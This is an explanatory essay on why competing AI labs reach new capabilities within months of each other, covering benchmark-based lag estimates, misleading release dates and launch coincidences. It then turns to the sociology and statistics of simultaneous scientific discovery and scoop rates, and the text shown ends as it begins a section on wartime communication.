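# Why competing AI labs reach new capabilities at nearly the same time

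## What counts as a near-simultaneous advance

Frontier labs are the few companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of ability reached at the time. They tend to reach new abilities within weeks or months of one another. Among them, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have traded the top position since 2023. xAI and Meta in the United States, and Moonshot, Alibaba and DeepSeek in China, follow some months behind.

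An AI lab seldom stays ahead of its competitors for more than a few months, even if it guards its methods and outspends most of them. In many other industries, companies that do this stay ahead for years. The reason AI leads are so short matters for safety as well as for business. A lab considering whether to hold back a dangerous model needs to know whether the delay would keep the ability out of the world for a while or whether a competitor would soon have it anyway, and that depends on where the competitor gets it.

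### The basic terms

Most of the models discussed here are large language models, programs that learn to produce text from very large collections of text. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Labs improve their models by using more compute or by using it more efficiently. Algorithmic progress means improvements in method or data that give the same performance for less compute. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by this efficiency gain, so a lab that doubles its efficiency with the same training compute doubles its effective compute.

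A reasoning model is a language model trained by reinforcement learning (trial, error and reward) to work through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI released the first ones in September 2024, and several rivals followed within months. An open-weight model is one whose maker publishes the learned numbers inside it, so anyone can download and run it. Closed models stay on their makers' servers, and customers send requests to them.

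Labs compare models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. A single benchmark is useful only over a limited range of ability, so Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on the field, combines many of them into the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI fits an S-shaped curve to each benchmark, relating a model's general ability to its expected score, and gives more weight to the most informative benchmarks. The units are arbitrary, and Epoch AI set the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model released in June 2024, scores 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, scores 150. Since September 2024 the best score has risen by about 14 points a year, so one point corresponds to roughly 26 days of progress.

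Algorithmic progress is clear on this scale. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, took about 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations to train. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, from January 2026, took about 5.8 × 10²⁴, a little over a quarter as many, and scores about 22 points higher.

### Four explanations

There are four common explanations of why the labs stay so close:

- People carry know-how from one lab to another when they change jobs or talk to friends.
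- Published papers and released products show rivals what works, and rivals can even train on a product's outputs, a practice known as distillation.
- All the labs look at the same evidence about what to build next, and so place the same bet at about the same time.
- Each lab finds the result by independent discovery, without information from the others about that result.

The explanations based on people, papers and products each involve a channel through which information about a result passes between labs. Independent discovery is the claim that no such information passed, but it doesn't explain why two labs found the same thing in the same season rather than five years apart. A shared empirical gradient, meaning evidence open to every lab that the same next step will improve performance, would explain the timing. One example is a benchmark trend. Another is a scaling law, a fitted formula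 that predicts a model's performance from its size, data and compute. Two labs that extend the same curve and buy the hardware needed to follow it can reach the same result together without communicating, so a discovery can be both independent and the result of shared evidence.

A near-simultaneous advance can also be part transfer and part discovery. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay on whether labs with little compute can stay competitive, raises the possibility of a "four minute mile" effect, named after the running record that several athletes broke soon after Roger Bannister did. In this effect, one lab's breakthrough shows the others that it is possible, and they put effort into it. A lab that hears only that the breakthrough happened and then works out its own method has learned of the possibility from another lab but discovered the method independently. Any claim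 of independent discovery therefore has to specify which part was independent.

### How large the lags are

A lag is the time between one lab reaching a capability and another lab reaching it. Between leading labs, it can be very short. As of 1 September 2026, Epoch AI scored Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 at 162.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro at 161.7, a difference well within the margin of error. Fable 5 came out 47 days after GPT-5.5 Pro.

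The other labs were further back. The table shows the lag of the best model each had released by that date, calculated in two ways from Epoch AI's scores. The first counts from the day any lab first released a model that scored at least as high, and the second from the day the fitted trend line for the frontier passed that score.

| Lab | Best model (2026) | Score | First model to score as high | Lag from that model | Lag from trend line |
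|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot | Kimi K3, 16 July | 157.3 | GPT-5.4 Pro, 5 March | 4.4 months | 5.1 months |
| Alibaba | Qwen 3.8 Max, 2 August | 156.4 | GPT-5.4, 5 March | 4.9 months | 6.5 months |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 3.7 Flash, 13 August | 157.1 | GPT-5.4 Pro, 5 March | 5.3 months | 6.2 months |
| Meta | Muse Spark 1.2, 5 August | 155.2 | GPT-5.3 Codex, 5 February | 6.0 months | 7.6 months |
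| xAI | Grok 4.6, 12 August | 156.2 | GPT-5.3 Codex, 5 February | 6.2 months | 7.0 months |
| DeepSeek | V4 Pro 0813, 13 August | 155.2 | GPT-5.3 Codex, 5 February | 6.2 months | 7.9 months |

These figures are not accurate to the decimal, because the 90% intervals around the scores are about four points wide, which is more than three months of progress. Models are also released at intervals, so a small difference in score can change a lag by months. Had Muse Spark 1.2 scored a tenth of a point lower, GPT-5.2 Pro of December 2025 would have been the first model to match it, and Meta's lag would have gone from 6.0 months to 7.8. The blogger scaling01 writes in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that comparing a lagging model with the next frontier model above or below it biases the estimate in one direction or the other, and that smooth lines are probably better. Google's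 position also partly reflects its release schedule. Epoch AI's list has nothing from Google's larger Pro line after February, so a model from the smaller Flash line represents the whole company.

Leads have become shorter since the first years of the race. GPT-4 topped the index for roughly a year. By Epoch AI's 2026 count, the next longest lead, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. But a lab can lead for much longer than any one of its models, because its new models often overtake its old ones. OpenAI held first place from 16 April to 18 November 2025 with four models in succession, and again from 11 December 2025 to 9 June 2026 with another four.

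Estimates of how far open-weight models trail the best closed models range from about three months to ten. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running collection of its findings, put the average gap at around three months in October 2025 and at four months for January to May 2026. The lag is longer in cybersecurity. Epoch AI found in October 2026 that the leading open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched the scores of the best closed models from six to seven months earlier. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) got a similar result from its own tests. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025.

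Some of this spread comes from the choice of test. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten on private ones, whose questions developers cannot see. Developers can tune a model to a public test, and Epoch AI notes some evidence that makers of open-weight models do so more aggressively. If they do, Epoch AI's index understates the gap. The estimate also depends on how points are converted to months. The four-month average for early 2026 corresponds to a gap of 8 points, similar to the gap between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. At a rate of 14 points a year, 8 points would be nearly seven months.

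Much of the open-weight gap is also a gap between China and the United States, because Chinese companies make most of the leading open-weight models. Epoch AI found that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the lag ranging from four to 14 months. Differences in compute account for part of this lag.

One recent lead looks much larger than any of these. The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents' work on real freelance projects is at least as good as a professional's. When Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) introduced it, the best agent scored 2.5%. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* (July 2026) reported 15.8% for Claude Fable 5 and 6.3% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2 and about 21% for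 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

The apparent size of a lead depends on how it is measured. On one demanding test, Anthropic's lead over OpenAI doubled in percentage points between July and November, from under 10 to about 20, but the ratio of their scores fell from 2.5 to 2. In log-odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), the natural unit for an S-shaped curve, the lead stayed at about 1.0. GPT-6 Astra, released around the start of September, beat the score of Fable 5, a model from early June, so OpenAI took only about three months to pass Anthropic's earlier level. This comparison is rough because the two sets of scores come from different publishers, and the software around a model can shift its results. On a broader test, the general index of the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis (2026), GPT-6 Astra was level in September with Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic's best public model at the time.

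### Why dates mislead

All of these lags are based on release dates, and a release can come long after the discovery behind it. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it seven months later. The choice of date can also change which lab appears to be first. Epoch AI lists OpenAI's reasoning model o3 as published on 20 December 2024, when OpenAI announced it with test results, and released on 16 April 2025. Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro came out between those dates, so it counts as the leading model for 16 days by release date, but OpenAI was first by more than three months by announcement date. Models also change without a launch. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer checkpoint (a saved version from later in development) of a model AISI had already tested did clearly better on the same simulated attacks.

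Companies consider each other's plans when choosing launch dates. OpenAI presented GPT-4o on 13 May 2024, the day before Google presented an updated Gemini 1.5 Pro at its yearly developer conference, whose date had been announced well in advance. In November 2026 OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* followed Anthropic's launch of Fable 5.2 by eight days. Willison (2026), in *GPT‑6.2 Astra and GPT‑6.2 Sol*, points out that both companies had also cut the price of their top model by the same amount, from $10 to $8 per million input tokens (the word fragments that models read) and from $50 to $40 per million output tokens. A company can match a price in an afternoon, but training a model takes far longer. *Keeping up with the GPTs* supposes three months even at a lab that already knows the recipe, so a rival model that appears within a week or two must have been well under way before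 the first launch. Gaps that short are evidence about marketing, and perhaps about a common starting point some months earlier, but they cannot be evidence that one lab copied the other's new product.

Benchmarks can make models of different ability look tied. Near the top of an S-shaped curve, a large difference in ability barely changes the score. An improvement that lifts one model from 50% to 73% would lift another from 98% to only 99.3%. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 both succeeded nearly every time on the longest tasks in AISI's cyber suite, so AISI could not say how far beyond those tasks either model could go. Two labs whose models both score 99% may be a month or a year apart. The same happens at the bottom of the curve, where all models look equally weak on a test that none of them can do.

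An outside deadline can also lead two labs to announce results within days of each other. The best-known case is the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students with six problems worth seven points each. Students took it on 15 and 16 July. On 19 July, OpenAI announced that an experimental reasoning model had solved five of the problems, scoring 35 points out of 42, the minimum for a gold medal. On 21 July, Google DeepMind announced the same score for a version of Gemini. Both systems failed on the sixth problem.

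The contest calendar partly explains the close timing, since no lab could have attempted these problems before the middle of July. Either system might have been capable of gold in the spring. The two-day gap also means little, because Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, said the company had waited after the organisers asked AI labs to let the students have their moment first. The identical scores are weaker evidence than they appear, since the sixth problem was far harder than the rest and any system that could solve only the first five would score 35. The case does give a looser bound for Google DeepMind. Its systems scored 28 points at the 2024 contest, one short of gold, and needed up to three days for some problems, so it reached gold under the students' time limits at some point in the twelve months before July 2025. OpenAI published no comparable attempt in 2024, so its progress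 to that level is harder to date. Neither company's result led immediately to a product, and OpenAI said it would not release a model with that level of mathematical ability for several months.

### How often launches coincide by chance

Even when the dates are accurate, some releases will fall close together by chance. Suppose five labs each release a model every two months on average, at random and independently of one another. After any given release, the other four labs together average 4 releases per 61 days, or 0.46 per week. The chance that none of them releases a model within seven days is *e*^(−0.46), or about 63%, so the chance that at least one does is about 37%.

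The chance that a rival's launch will coincide with a given launch rises quickly as the criterion loosens. If five labs ignored each other, there would be a 60% chance of a rival launching within a week before or after, and an 86% chance of one launching within the 30 days after. A launch within the month therefore doesn't by itself show that a competitor was responding.

Real launches come close to this pattern. Epoch AI's list has 26 launch days for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta from 1 January to 13 August 2026. This count includes both small and large models, and several models from one lab on the same day count once. The last launch day is excluded because the list stops there. For 14 of the remaining 25, a rival launched on the same day or in the following seven days. Random timing at the labs' actual rates, which were faster than one launch every two months, would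 give about 13.

Same-day launches are a better test of deliberate timing. There were three: OpenAI and Anthropic on 5 February, Anthropic and xAI on 17 February, and OpenAI and Meta on 9 July. If each lab had picked weekdays at random, there would be between one and two same-day launches on average, and three or more about a quarter of the time.

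## What sociologists found about simultaneous invention

Scientists made the same discoveries at about the same time long before AI labs existed. Isaac Newton and Gottfried Leibniz both invented calculus in the late seventeenth century, and in 1876 Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed patent papers for the telephone within hours of each other. Sociologists used cases like these to argue that a discovery comes when the conditions are right, whoever is working at the time. If that is right, AI labs could keep reaching new capabilities at nearly the same time even if no information passed between them.

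### From Kroeber to Merton

In *The Superorganic* (1917), the anthropologist Alfred Kroeber argued that inventors are born with their ability but get the content of their inventions from the civilisation around them. His best example was natural selection. Charles Darwin had kept the idea largely to himself for about twenty years when Alfred Russel Wallace sent him the same idea in 1858. Kroeber imagined Wallace dying at sea and Darwin dying of an illness before publishing. He thought somebody else would soon have done the work, because if Wallace was that close behind Darwin, others were probably close behind Wallace.

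Kroeber also cited Gregor Mendel, whose rules of heredity went almost unnoticed when he published them in the 1860s. In 1900 three botanists found the same rules within weeks of each other. Kroeber concluded that the discovery could only have happened in 1900, but Mendel had already made it. The case better fits the weaker claim that a finding has little effect until other people are working on problems it helps to solve.

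Kroeber influenced the sociologist William Ogburn, as *William Fielding Ogburn* recounts. In 1922 Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published a list of 148 discoveries and inventions that two or more people had made independently. They concluded, according to the summary in AcaWiki's *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, that an invention is inevitable once its preconditions are in place and doesn't depend on any single inventor. Ogburn thought the steamboat was an easy case, since anyone who had boats and steam engines was likely to combine them. He was less sure about the wheel, which people seem to have invented only once. He also admitted that he couldn't describe the aeroplane's preconditions well enough to explain why it wasn't invented ten years earlier.

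The list is better evidence that discoverers worked independently than that they made their discoveries at the same time. About 130 of its entries give dates for at least two discoverers. In roughly 40% of those, all the dates fall within about a year of each other, but in about a third they span ten years or more.

Robert Merton, the American sociologist who developed the theory furthest, called a discovery made independently by several people a multiple, and one made by only one person a singleton. In *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, Merton (1963) wrote that discoveries become "virtually inevitable" when the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated and an appreciable number of investigators have turned their attention to the problem, either because society needs the answer or because earlier work in the field led them to it.

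Merton pointed out that historians know who solved a problem but usually don't know how many others worked on it and failed, so nobody can say how many people of what ability it takes to make a solution likely within a given time. If funders tried to avoid waste by paying for only one attempt, the discovery might not come at all in that period. Merton therefore defended duplicated research on hard problems as insurance. He also fit genius into the theory by arguing that a great scientist does the work of a considerable number of lesser ones, who would eventually have made the same discoveries between them.

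### Multiples cut short

Most discoveries have only one name attached to them, which seems to count against the theory. Ogburn partly explained this by noting that once an invention is widely known, no one has a reason to invent it again. Merton went further in a 1961 paper, quoted in *Classics in Historiography of Science*, and proposed that "all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples". On this view, many discoveries are credited to one person because several people were working toward the same result, one of them published first, and the rest read the paper and stopped.

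Merton drew part of his evidence from how scientists behave. They hide early work, publish too soon and fight over priority, as people would if they expected rivals to be close behind. The historian John Hedley Brooke considers this one of Merton's more plausible arguments. Still, it is only evidence about what scientists believe, and a scientist who would lose all the credit by coming second has good reason to hurry even if a rival is unlikely.

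Discoveries that stayed hidden are better evidence, because news of them could not have stopped anyone else from making the same discovery. The English physicist Henry Cavendish left much of his work unpublished when he died in 1810, and other people later made many of the same discoveries. *Re-inventing Willis* tracks a small family of mathematical models whose inventors often didn't know of earlier versions. In the 1840s, Bienaymé and Cournot described the branching process, a model of how family lines grow or die out. At least six other people or groups reinvented it over the next hundred years.

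This evidence also has a selection problem, since historians often notice a forgotten result only because somebody found it again. Cavendish is a stronger case than most because his papers survived, so historians could compare all of them with later physics, including any results that nobody had repeated. But the phrase "in principle" makes Merton's general claim hard to test, because if every singleton might have become a multiple, no number of singletons can count against it.

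### Whether the discoveries were the same

Critics attacked the 1922 list as vague about what counts as the same discovery. The classic study of this problem is Thomas Kuhn's 1959 essay on energy conservation, the principle that energy changes form but is never lost. Kuhn, a historian of science, looked at twelve people who grasped at least part of the idea between about 1830 and 1854. Four of them, including James Joule and Hermann von Helmholtz, stated a general principle and backed it with numbers. Others calculated only how much work a given amount of heat can do, and some believed that all natural forces were forms of a single force but had no way to measure it. Kuhn concluded that they had found pieces of a theory that later scientists put together. Ogburn and Thomas had listed these findings as two separate multiples, with Joule and Julius Mayer in both.

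A defender can reply that a dozen people finding pieces of one theory in 25 years still needs an explanation. INSEAD Knowledge's *Innovation Plucked from the Zeitgeist* attributes the cluster to scientific advances, widespread interest in engines and the popularity of *Naturphilosophie*, a school of thought strongest in the German-speaking countries, where a disproportionate share of the discoverers lived. Merton had shared conditions like these in mind. Ogburn and Thomas also knew about the problem, and they left out the circulation of the blood because William Harvey's account differed too much from Andrea Cesalpino's earlier one, and put question marks beside some doubtful names. A more recent approach treats sameness as a matter of degree. The INSEAD article describes a collection of 10,927 pairs of papers that later authors credit jointly, with several measures of how alike the two papers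 are, so that researchers can set their own threshold for sameness.

Some discoveries also seem to depend on one person's curiosity even when many people have the means to make them. Ione (1999), in *Multiple Discovery*, gives the example of X-rays. By 1895 many physicists were working with the type of vacuum tube that produces them. Two men in Philadelphia had made an X-ray picture years earlier and filed it away, and William Crookes, who invented the tube, had noticed fogged photographic plates near it and blamed faulty equipment. Wilhelm Röntgen was the one who investigated. Nobody was looking for X-rays, so Merton's condition about attention didn't hold. The example therefore doesn't contradict the theory, but it does mean that the theory explains little about discoveries nobody is looking for.

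### Whether the discoverers were independent

Some people on the lists had heard about each other's work. Ogburn and Thomas included Galileo among the claimants to the telescope, but by his own account he built his in 1609 after hearing that someone in the Netherlands had made one. He learned from the report that the instrument was possible and roughly what it did, then worked out how to build it. Leibniz read some of Newton's unpublished mathematics on a visit to London in 1676. Kroeber counted the South Pole, which two expeditions reached in the same summer, though Robert Scott had known for over a year that Roald Amundsen was racing him.

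People can be in contact without copying each other. Leibniz's notes from London are about infinite series, and historians now generally agree that he and Newton developed calculus separately. In other cases, contact was very unlikely. Seki Takakazu in Japan and Jacob Bernoulli in Switzerland both found the sequence now called the Bernoulli numbers while Japan was almost closed to Europeans. Their books appeared after their deaths, in 1712 and 1713.

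Darwin and Wallace are harder to classify. *Progression of the Inevitable* points out that both arrived at natural selection after reading the same book by Thomas Malthus on population growth. That shared source, one of Merton's accumulated prerequisites, is compatible with independent discovery because Malthus didn't give either man the other's answer. But the two also exchanged letters before 1858, and Wallace knew that Darwin was working on how species arise. Darwin's discovery was clearly independent, because he had written the theory out in 1844.

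### Chance models

A list of multiples cannot show how common they are, because it leaves out discoveries that only one person made or that nobody made. Measuring their frequency directly requires other evidence, such as how often scientists get scooped. Clancy concludes in *How common is independent discovery?* that repetition is fairly common for ideas already known to be important and less so for the rest. In the 1960s and 1970s, two researchers instead tried to estimate the missing cases with a model.

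The historian Derek de Solla Price compared discoveries to apples on a tree. A thousand blindfolded people each reach up at random for one of a thousand apples. Some apples get one hand, some get several and some get none. The psychologist Dean Keith Simonton developed the idea in 1978. He supposed that many people try to make a given discovery and that each attempt has a small chance of success. If μ is the average number of successes per possible discovery, and the attempts don't affect each other, the chance that exactly *k* people succeed follows the Poisson distribution:

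*P*(*k*) = *e*^(−μ) μ^*k* / *k*!

With Price's tree, μ is 1. The chance that nobody makes a particular discovery is *e*^(−1), or 37%. The chance that exactly one person makes it is also 37%, which leaves 26% for two or more. People therefore make 63% of the possible discoveries, and about 42% of those (26 divided by 63) are multiples.

| Average number of discoverers (μ) | Nobody | One person | Two or more | Multiples as a share of actual discoveries |
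|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 61% | 30% | 9% | 23% |
| 1 | 37% | 37% | 26% | 42% |
| 2 | 14% | 27% | 59% | 69% |
| 3 | 5% | 15% | 80% | 84% |

These numbers weaken the argument that multiples show discoveries to be inevitable. If each possible discovery has an average of one discoverer, multiples are common, yet more than a third of possible discoveries are not made during the period. Discoveries are nearly inevitable only if the average is about three or more.

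Someone who has just made a discovery is more likely to have a co-discoverer than the share of multiples suggests. When μ is 1, 42% of discoveries are multiples. But for any one discoverer, the number of others who make the same discovery also follows a Poisson distribution with an average of 1, so the chance that there is at least one is 63%. This figure is higher because a discovery with four discoverers counts once in a list of discoveries but four times in a survey of discoverers. A lab wondering whether a rival will repeat its result is in the discoverer's position.

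Price tested his model against the 264 multiples that Merton had collected. With a thousand apples, the model also gives 264 multiples, so the counts can be compared directly. It predicts 184 discoveries with two discoverers, 61 with three and 15 with four. Merton had 179, 51 and 17. That is a good fit for such a simple model, but the model fails for the largest multiples. It predicts about four discoveries with five or more discoverers, and Merton had 17.

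### The long tail

Li, Lin and Wu (2025), in *Is Science Inevitable?*, tested the Poisson model on a much larger scale, using more than 40 million journal articles from 1900 to 2020. Nobody could read that many papers to see which ones made the same discovery, so they used citations. Their measure, the disruption index, compares three groups of later papers:

*D* = (*N*ᵢ − *N*ⱼ) / (*N*ᵢ + *N*ⱼ + *N*ₖ)

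Here *N*ᵢ is the number of later papers that cite a given article but none of its references, *N*ⱼ is the number that cite both, and *N*ₖ is the number that cite only the references. A high score means that later authors cite the article in place of the work it built on. Li and colleagues selected 12,564 articles with at least 100 citations and a score above 0.2, and found each one's most-cited reference. They counted articles that displaced the same reference as versions of the same breakthrough. In the 1930s, for example, Alonzo Church and Alan Turing each reformulated a result of Kurt Gödel's in a different mathematical language.

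The number of papers per breakthrough had a long tail, with far more breakthroughs shared by many papers than a Poisson distribution would produce. Li and colleagues found the same pattern in Merton's list, in Simonton's list of 1,434 multiples, and in 880 cases from a database of protein structures. The agreement matters because the protein cases rest on the similarity of the molecules, not on citations or a historian's judgement.

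A long tail could arise because some discoveries are much easier or more attractive than others. Suppose half of all possible discoveries have an average of 1.8 discoverers and the other half have 0.2. The overall average is still 1, but the share of discoveries with five or more discoverers rises from 0.4% to 1.8%, and the share that nobody makes rises from 37% to 49%. So a long tail is compatible with some results being nearly inevitable and many others being easy to miss.

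News of one group's progress could produce the same pattern. If it draws others to the problem, the attempts are no longer independent, and successes will cluster on a few discoveries. The counts alone can't distinguish this from differences in difficulty. For AI labs, the corresponding question is whether they are following the same evidence or each other.

The citation test is also weak evidence that the papers were equivalent or independent. To check equivalence, Li and colleagues looked at the top 2% of papers by disruption score and found that 62% were in the same field as their most-cited reference, against 1.5% by chance. But two molecular biology papers can displace the same reference without making the same discovery. Li and colleagues also say that Rosalind Franklin and Raymond Gosling proposed the double helix of DNA independently of James Watson and Francis Crick in 1953, which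 is doubtful because Watson and Crick had seen X-ray evidence from Franklin's work before they finished their model. They conclude that breakthroughs are inevitable under the right conditions, but their data contain only breakthroughs that happened, so they can't show how many never did.

### Applying the theory to AI labs

Merton's theory can explain why AI labs advance together only if they all have the prerequisites for an advance at about the same time. Published methods are open to everyone, and scaling laws may be a similar modern prerequisite, since they let a lab estimate how much a model will improve with more compute. Access to hardware is more limited. Any well-equipped physics department in 1895 could own a Crookes tube, but only a few companies can afford a frontier training run, so Merton's warning about having too few investigators is relevant. However, the number of companies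 probably understates the number of attempts, because one large lab can have many teams trying different approaches.

The labs would also have to be working on the same problem before any of them announced a solution, since the X-ray case shows that having the means is not enough. The theory alone doesn't predict lags of a few months, since many of the multiples on the 1922 list are decades apart. A short lag needs something more, such as a prerequisite that reaches every lab within the same few months and a problem that takes each of them about as long to solve.

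Whether two labs have made the same advance depends on why they are being compared. Two models with equal scores may work as differently as the theories of Kuhn's twelve scientists. If the concern is a dangerous ability, the second lab's method hardly matters, but it matters a great deal for working out where that lab got its result, because two labs are less likely to arrive at the same unusual technique by chance than to reach the same score.

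Two labs can be independent in the strict sense even if both have read the same earlier papers, as Darwin and Wallace both read Malthus. But a lab that starts work after hearing of a rival's success can, like Galileo, be independent only in its method. To establish strict independence, an outsider would need dated records, such as training logs or internal test results, showing that the second lab had the result before it heard anything about the first lab's success. Darwin's 1844 essay is a record of this kind, but AI companies rarely publish theirs, so outsiders usually can't tell from release dates alone whether the second lab needed the news.

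## How often the same discovery is made twice

Lists of duplicate discoveries can't show how common duplicates are. To measure the rate, a researcher needs a collection of discoveries that weren't chosen for being duplicates, and a rule for recognising the duplicates in it.

The most relevant studies estimate that the same discovery is made twice between 0.02% and 6% of the time. If AI labs matched each other's discoveries that rarely, their leads would last for years. But the rate is higher for discoveries that many people can see are worth making. Researchers also seem to keep working on the same problems partly because they communicate with each other.

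### Five counts

The sociologist Warren Hagstrom asked scientists whether anyone had beaten them to a result. *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (Hill and Stein, 2025) used the dated records of a protein database. Painter and colleagues tracked new technical terms, Michaël Bikard tracked citations, and Ganguli, Lin and Reynolds collected patent disputes. The protein figure below comes from Hill and Stein, and the others come from Clancy or from the counts he gives.

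| Study | Field | What counts as a duplicate | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hagstrom | Four sciences, 1966 | A rival has already published the scientist's current project | 1.2%, or about 2.5% over a whole project |
| Hill and Stein | Protein structures, 1999–2017 | A rival's structure comes out while a finished one awaits release | 2.9% |
| Painter and colleagues | Evolutionary medicine, 2007–2011 | Two or more papers introduce the same lasting term in the same year | 5.6% |
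| Bikard | Biomedical papers | Later authors repeatedly cite two papers side by side | 10,927 pairs in 29.3 million papers, or 0.04% |
| Ganguli, Lin and Reynolds | US patents, 1998–2014 | The patent office rules on which of two applicants invented first | 0.02% |

Hagstrom surveyed 1,947 mathematicians, physicists, chemists and biologists. About 63% said somebody had beaten them to a result at least once, and 16% said it had happened more than once. Only 1.2%, around two dozen people, said it had already happened on their current project. Clancy assumes the average project was half finished, so he doubles this to estimate a risk of about 2.5% per project. That low rate is compatible with the 63%, because a scientist who does 40 projects at a 2.5% risk each has a 64% chance of being beaten on at least one.

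The protein data are better because they don't depend on anyone's memory. Structural biologists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, and journals require them to upload each result to the Protein Data Bank before publication. The entry usually stays secret for two to six months. Hill and Stein counted a race whenever two teams had both uploaded essentially the same protein before either entry became public, so neither could have copied the other's entry. They found 1,611 races among 67,297 projects. About 5% of projects were in a race, and a project's overall chance of losing a race was 2.9%.

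An earlier version of *Scooped!* (Hill and Stein, 2023) describes one such race between teams in California and Leiden, which uploaded the structure of the same enzyme complex a week apart in 2013. The Leiden team learned of the Californian paper while its own was under review and reported that the two structures were essentially the same.

This definition is strict. Hill and Stein drop races in which the two releases were less than two weeks apart, and their main count leaves out teams that were still working when a rival published. Where the records had enough detail, Hill and Stein found 979 teams that lost after uploading and another 1,778 that had collected their X-ray data but not yet uploaded a structure. Counting both would nearly triple the number of duplicates. But the teams that were still working could learn from the winner. They were about 8 percentage points more likely than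 the other losers to use an existing structure as a template, and many widened their projects to add something new. An AI lab halfway through a project when a rival announces success is in a similar position.

Scientists think duplication is much more common than it is. Hill and Stein asked 822 structural biologists to imagine that they had just finished a very promising project. On average, they put the chance of losing to a rival before publication at 27%, but the rate for comparable projects in the database was 8.1%. This weakens Merton's argument that scientists' hurry shows duplication is common, since people who overestimate the risk threefold would hurry even if it were low.

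The other three counts are harder to interpret. Painter and colleagues found that 197 of 3,488 new terms were introduced by more than one paper in the same year, but they didn't remove cases where one author wrote both papers. Clancy thinks the true figure is probably 2 or 3%. Bikard's pairs don't give a usable rate because nobody knows how many of the 29.3 million papers could have met his method's requirements. Each paper in a pair needs at least five citations, and at least three papers citing both must be available in full.

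Patent disputes give the lowest figure. Until 2013 the United States awarded a patent to the first person to invent something, even if someone else applied first, so the patent office had to settle competing claims. It decided 1,329 such cases, compared with about 6.3 million successful applications. Many duplicates never lead to a dispute, because an inventor who finds an earlier patent has little reason to apply. Clancy also estimates from rejected applications that inventors might repeat up to 8% of patented inventions over a decade. That figure could be too high, since some of those applicants may have been trying to adapt a patent they had read.

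### How long a dropped idea stays undiscovered

Most of these counts cover people who were doing the same thing at nearly the same time. They don't directly say whether a discovery would eventually have happened without its discoverer. Clancy makes a rough estimate by treating the risk of losing to a rival as a hazard rate, the chance per unit of time that something not yet done gets done. If the chance is *p* each year and never changes, the chance that an idea is still undiscovered after *t* years is

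(1 − *p*)^*t*

If a dropped idea has a 2% chance of being rediscovered each year, there is a 67% chance that nobody has found it after twenty years. At 3% a year, that chance is 54%. The odds of rediscovery become even after 23 to 34 years. Clancy thinks these figures probably overstate the chance of rediscovery, because he assumes that a project takes one year. If it takes two, and the 2 to 3% chance covers the whole project, the chance that nobody has found the idea after twenty years is 74 to 82%.

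Protein structures, however, seem much easier to replace than Clancy's calculation implies. Hill and Stein's 2.9% is the risk of being scooped during the wait between upload and release, which usually lasts months. If the wait is six months, the yearly risk is 5.7%, and the chance that nobody finds the structure in twenty years falls to 31%. If it is two months, the yearly risk is 16% and the chance falls to 3%. These figures assume a constant rate, which is a strong assumption over twenty years because a problem may get easier as tools improve, or people may lose interest in it.

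The result also depends heavily on how important the idea is. Clancy supposes that an important idea might have a 10% chance of being rediscovered each year. It would then have only a 12% chance of going twenty years without being rediscovered, and an even chance of being rediscovered within seven. The 10% is an illustration that nobody has measured, but there is good evidence that important ideas attract more people.

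### Ideas that look important in advance

In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein (2025) predicted how many citations each protein structure would receive, using only what scientists could have known before they started, including the type of protein, the organism it came from and the number of earlier papers about it. They didn't rely on the citation counts of finished papers because a race might itself draw attention to a result.

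More than 10% of the structures with the highest predicted citations were in races, compared with less than 6% of those with the lowest. The real difference may be larger, because the predictions explained only about 18% of the variation in papers' citation rankings and so probably misranked many proteins. A few proteins also attract far more interest than the rest. Clancy notes that the busiest group of near-identical proteins in Hill and Stein's data had almost 50 times as many submissions as the median group.

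Scientists expect this pattern. Hill and Stein asked 309 structural biologists how likely it was that another team was working on a project very similar to theirs. Those randomly told to expect publication in a top journal said 72%, and those told to expect a mid-ranking journal said 57%. A larger survey, with 8,237 responses, found a difference in the same direction in every field it covered, with the biggest in structural biology.

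Competition also makes people work faster. Structural biologists planned to finish in 11 months if they imagined that a rival was very likely, and in 17 months if they imagined that one was unlikely. If two teams each cut their working time by a third, the gap between their finishing dates also shrinks by a third. So an important problem can lead to both more duplicate discoveries and shorter gaps between them.

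Hill and Stein point out that important projects attract more competition only if researchers agree on which ones are important and can predict this in advance. The Covid-19 vaccine was an extreme case, with more than 150 teams looking for one, according to INSEAD Knowledge. X-rays were the opposite, because nobody was looking for them. Clancy concludes that the ideas most at risk of being lost are those whose importance becomes clear only afterwards.

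### What happened when communication stopped

If discoveries come once the necessary knowledge has accumulated, two groups with the same knowledge should make much the same discoveries even if they never communicate. Wars have provided a rough test of this. *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production* (Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger, 2018) studied the First World War, which split the leading scientific countries into two camps that had shared the same literature until 1914.

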